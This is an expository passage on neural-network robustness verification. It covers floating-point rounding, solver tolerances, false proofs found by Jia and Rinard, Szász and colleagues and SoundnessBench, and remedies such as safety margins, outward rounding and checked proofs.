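Anyone can check an adversarial example, however the attacker found it, by running the network on it once on the machine where the network will be used. A proof of robustness can't be checked this way because it covers too many images to run. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 stored values, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. The proof depends on every bound the verifier computed and every case it discarded, and a single error among them can hide an adversarial example.

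Even checking an adversarial example needs rules when the example is very close to a decision boundary. In earlier years of the verification competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed this in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted region. If the network's outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example does not count against another tool's proof. The organisers also fix the version of the software that runs the network, because another version could give a different result.

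### Rounding in the running network

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about 7 decimal digits and double precision about 16. After every addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

The order of the operations therefore affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1 and then the exact answer, 101. A unit in a neural network may add hundreds of products, and graphics processors split such sums among many cores. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together, and can even change from one run to the next.

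*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they also hold for every result the running network can produce.

The difference matters when the correct class leads by a tiny margin. In the small network from the first section, class B begins where f = 0.5. With a budget of 0.56666, an input of x = 0.2 can move up to 0.76666, where f = 0.49998. A verifier can correctly prove that every permitted input belongs to class A. But if rounding adds 0.00003 to the output at 0.76666, the running network returns class B.

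### What a solver accepts as zero

Integer-programming solvers also use floating-point numbers and accept small violations of their constraints. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver's default is to count a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 0.000001, and a binary variable as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1.

The second tolerance can let an inactive ReLU produce an output when its limits are loose, as Turner and colleagues warned. With y ≤ M·a and M = 1,000, accepting a = 0.00001 as zero still allows y = 0.01. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this effect "trickle flow". In *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), a thread on the solver's user forum, Renan Garcia explains how a variable that should have been zero could reach 0.045, which corresponds to an M of about 4,500. Tight limits make the answer more accurate as well as faster to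 find. In the small network, the upper limits for y₁ and y₂ are 0.4, so the same tolerance would allow an error of only 0.000004.

Trickle flow lets the solver accept solutions that the network cannot produce. The most direct result is a false adversarial example, which we can detect by running the network once on that input. But a false solution with too high a value can also make branch and bound discard genuine solutions.

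Users can reduce the integrality tolerance to 0.000000001, but Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* warns that very small values may greatly increase the running time. If the tolerance is too small, the solver may also make the opposite error and falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible, according to *GUROBI MIP Integrality* in the documentation for AIMMS, a modelling system that uses Gurobi. In a search for an adversarial example, "infeasible" means that none exists, so this error would produce a false proof.

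### Adversarial examples for certified images

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether rounding can invalidate real certificates from MIPVerify, using Gurobi as the solver. They trained one small convolutional architecture on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training and a penalty that makes more ReLUs stable. The perturbation budgets were 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

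For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified as robust and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just certify it. They then searched for adversarial examples within the budget, using five ways of computing the network's convolutions, all available in the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 dimmed images had an adversarial example that they could find.

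| How the convolutions are computed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which needs less computation but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. With that method, 25 of the 32 certified CIFAR-10 images had adversarial examples.

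These examples lay very close to the decision boundary. For each certified image, Jia and Rinard started from an image within the budget that, by the verifier's calculation, made the correct class's lead about as small as possible. The running network already misclassified this starting image in 18 cases. In another 17, the correct class led by less than 0.00000083, and tiny further changes to the pixels changed the label every time. Across all cases, the largest lead that such changes overcame was 0.00032.

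Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge, so the 82 cases don't show how often ordinary certificates fail. Adversarial accuracy measured on a normal test set would change only if some of its images were equally close to the edge, which is probably rare. The result matters more when an attacker can choose the inputs, because the attacker can also look for such images.

CROWN, an early bound-propagation method and an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds are looser than a complete verifier's, so it cannot certify an image with almost no margin. Rounding errors can still cause incomplete verifiers to fail, and Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

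### Networks that change with the hardware

Szász and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker supplies the network. They modified an MNIST classifier so that a normally negligible rounding difference determines which label the network gives. The modified networks normally classify 98.11% of the test images correctly, but accuracy falls to 0.11% when the rounding changes in the intended way.

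Two of their networks behaved differently in single and double precision. Others depended on the order of addition. One of these, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received the same images in groups of ten, with the same weights.

They then tested ten set-ups of eight well-known verifiers, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, a forerunner of the current α,β-CROWN. Each set-up was run on one network sensitive to precision and three sensitive to the order of addition. A set-up passed on a network only if it gave no proof for any of the first 100 test images. All ten failed on the precision-sensitive network and on the hardest of the order-sensitive networks. Six also failed on the order-sensitive network of medium difficulty, and none failed on the easiest.

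Szász and colleagues ran the hardest network in eight environments, and it never misbehaved. They argue that a verifier should still reject it, because nobody can list every order of addition that a complex system might use. That standard is demanding, and the networks sensitive to precision are stronger evidence because they failed when the precision changed.

The theoretically sound verifiers that failed may have been correct about the network in exact arithmetic, but the running network behaved differently. Differences this large are unlikely in a network trained with ordinary methods. But someone who receives a network from an untrusted source cannot rely on a robustness proof that ignores how the network will run. A gradient attack on the running network takes its rounding into account, although a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust.

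### Planted counterexamples and faulty verifiers

Programming errors can make a proof wrong even in exact arithmetic. They are hard to notice because for difficult problems nobody knows the right answer.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting PGD elsewhere. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps could find. The networks include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small transformers, with 10 to 75 inputs and two classes.

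The planted counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy very little space. The average L∞ distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 in one network, with a perturbation budget of 0.5, and 0.00073 in another, with a budget of 0.2. The verifiers rarely found the counterexamples either, and for most types of network they found none or only a few percent.

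Three of the four verifiers tested returned false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for all ten planted counterexamples in two convolutional networks with average pooling, when they split cases by activation.
- The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of the 30 in two transformers and a network that uses the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers. No verifier gave a false proof for any of the 16 other convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks.

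α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they use the same library to compute bounds. The library assumed that the pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since corrected this. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if they share code. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to part of Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

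Marabou had already produced false proofs in the 2023 competition, where it reported every property in the ViT benchmark as proved. Zhou and colleagues say the organisers later traced the errors to Marabou's use of an external solver. This is another reason to wait for confirmation of ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026.

The competition now includes its own version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably came from a bug. Five tools each proved 14 problems in the 2026 version, so that version evidently includes robust cases too. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for eight wrong answers on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN for one.

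This was α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the main track. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on safeNLP, and PyRAT had none. The published counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples.

### Margins, outward rounding and exact arithmetic

The easiest way to protect a proof against rounding errors is to add a safety margin. The user can verify a slightly larger budget than necessary, or require the correct class to win by a minimum amount. In the small network, this could mean requiring f ≤ 0.49 instead of f < 0.5. The proof would then tolerate errors of almost 0.01 in the output, and the largest certifiable budget for x = 0.2 would fall only from just under 0.5667 to about 0.5633.

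Requiring a margin of 0.001 would probably have prevented all 82 failures that Jia and Rinard found. But they warn that a fixed margin guarantees nothing on its own, because some networks can have much larger rounding errors. Anyone who controls the weights can also multiply the scores, and their rounding errors, by a large number. A proof that relies on a margin therefore also needs a proven limit on the rounding error.

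Outward rounding computes such a limit during verification by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up at each step. On the three-digit computer, adding 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 100 in that order gives a range from 100 to 103, which contains both the exact and the rounded totals. If the verifier adds the small numbers first, no rounding occurs and the range is exactly 101. That range contains the exact total but not the 100 that the running network would compute if it started with the largest number.

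Bounds rounded outward always contain the exact result, but Szász and colleagues prove that they are certain to contain the rounded result only if the verifier follows the right order of operations. When the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result. They suspect that finding that order is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find it.

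The practical drawback is therefore less freedom in how the network is run. If the hardware, precision and order of operations are fixed, a verifier can copy them and round outwards. A faster convolution method or a less precise chip would require a new analysis. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, but they don't offer such a verifier.

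Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding in the verifier by storing every number as a fraction. A single-precision weight has up to 24 binary digits, and multiplying two numbers roughly adds their lengths, so the fractions grow by about 24 digits with each layer. Jia and Rinard expected exact solving to be too slow for networks, though nobody had measured it. The program that computes the limits l and u would also have to be exact. Even then, the proof would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

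Changing the network can be easier. If all its weights and activations are whole numbers of limited size, or multiples of a fixed step, the computer can add them exactly in any order. Binarised networks are the extreme case, and proofs about them avoid most of these problems.

### Proofs that a separate program checks

A checked proof protects against errors in the search. The verifier records why it discarded each case, and a much simpler program confirms the reasons. For example, y₁ and y₂ cannot both be on in the small network, because their conditions add up to −0.2 ≥ 0, which is false. The verifier only has to record the conditions and an instruction to add them. A checker that uses exact fractions can then confirm the contradiction, regardless of how the verifier found it. The checker must also confirm that the recorded cases together cover every activation pattern.

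Checking is usually much easier than searching because it doesn't involve choosing which ReLU to split or which inequalities to combine. The largest search that Ren and colleagues recorded for α,β-CROWN examined 2,535 cases. If every split produced two cases, a checker would have to confirm the 1,268 final ones. But the verifier has to save the reason for each final case, and a method that relies on fast approximate arithmetic may need extra work to turn its bounds into exact ones.

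The strongest results so far are the checked proofs for binarised networks that Yang and colleagues produced in 2025. The competition does not yet require such proofs for networks in general. In their 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal and point to growing research in the area. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing method of producing proofs works with only one verifier and cannot test the others.

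A test that needs less computation is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every value inside it lies within the limits the verifier computed. A value outside the limits reveals a bug or a rounding error that the limits did not allow for, but finding no such value does not prove the limits correct. ACT includes this test and still gave ten wrong answers in the 2026 competition.

A checker can catch an error like the one in the shared library if it reads the original network file and computes the pooling itself. If it relies on the verifier's translation of the network instead, it may confirm a valid proof about the wrong function. Even with the right network, the proof covers only exact arithmetic unless the checker also models the rounding that occurs when the network runs.
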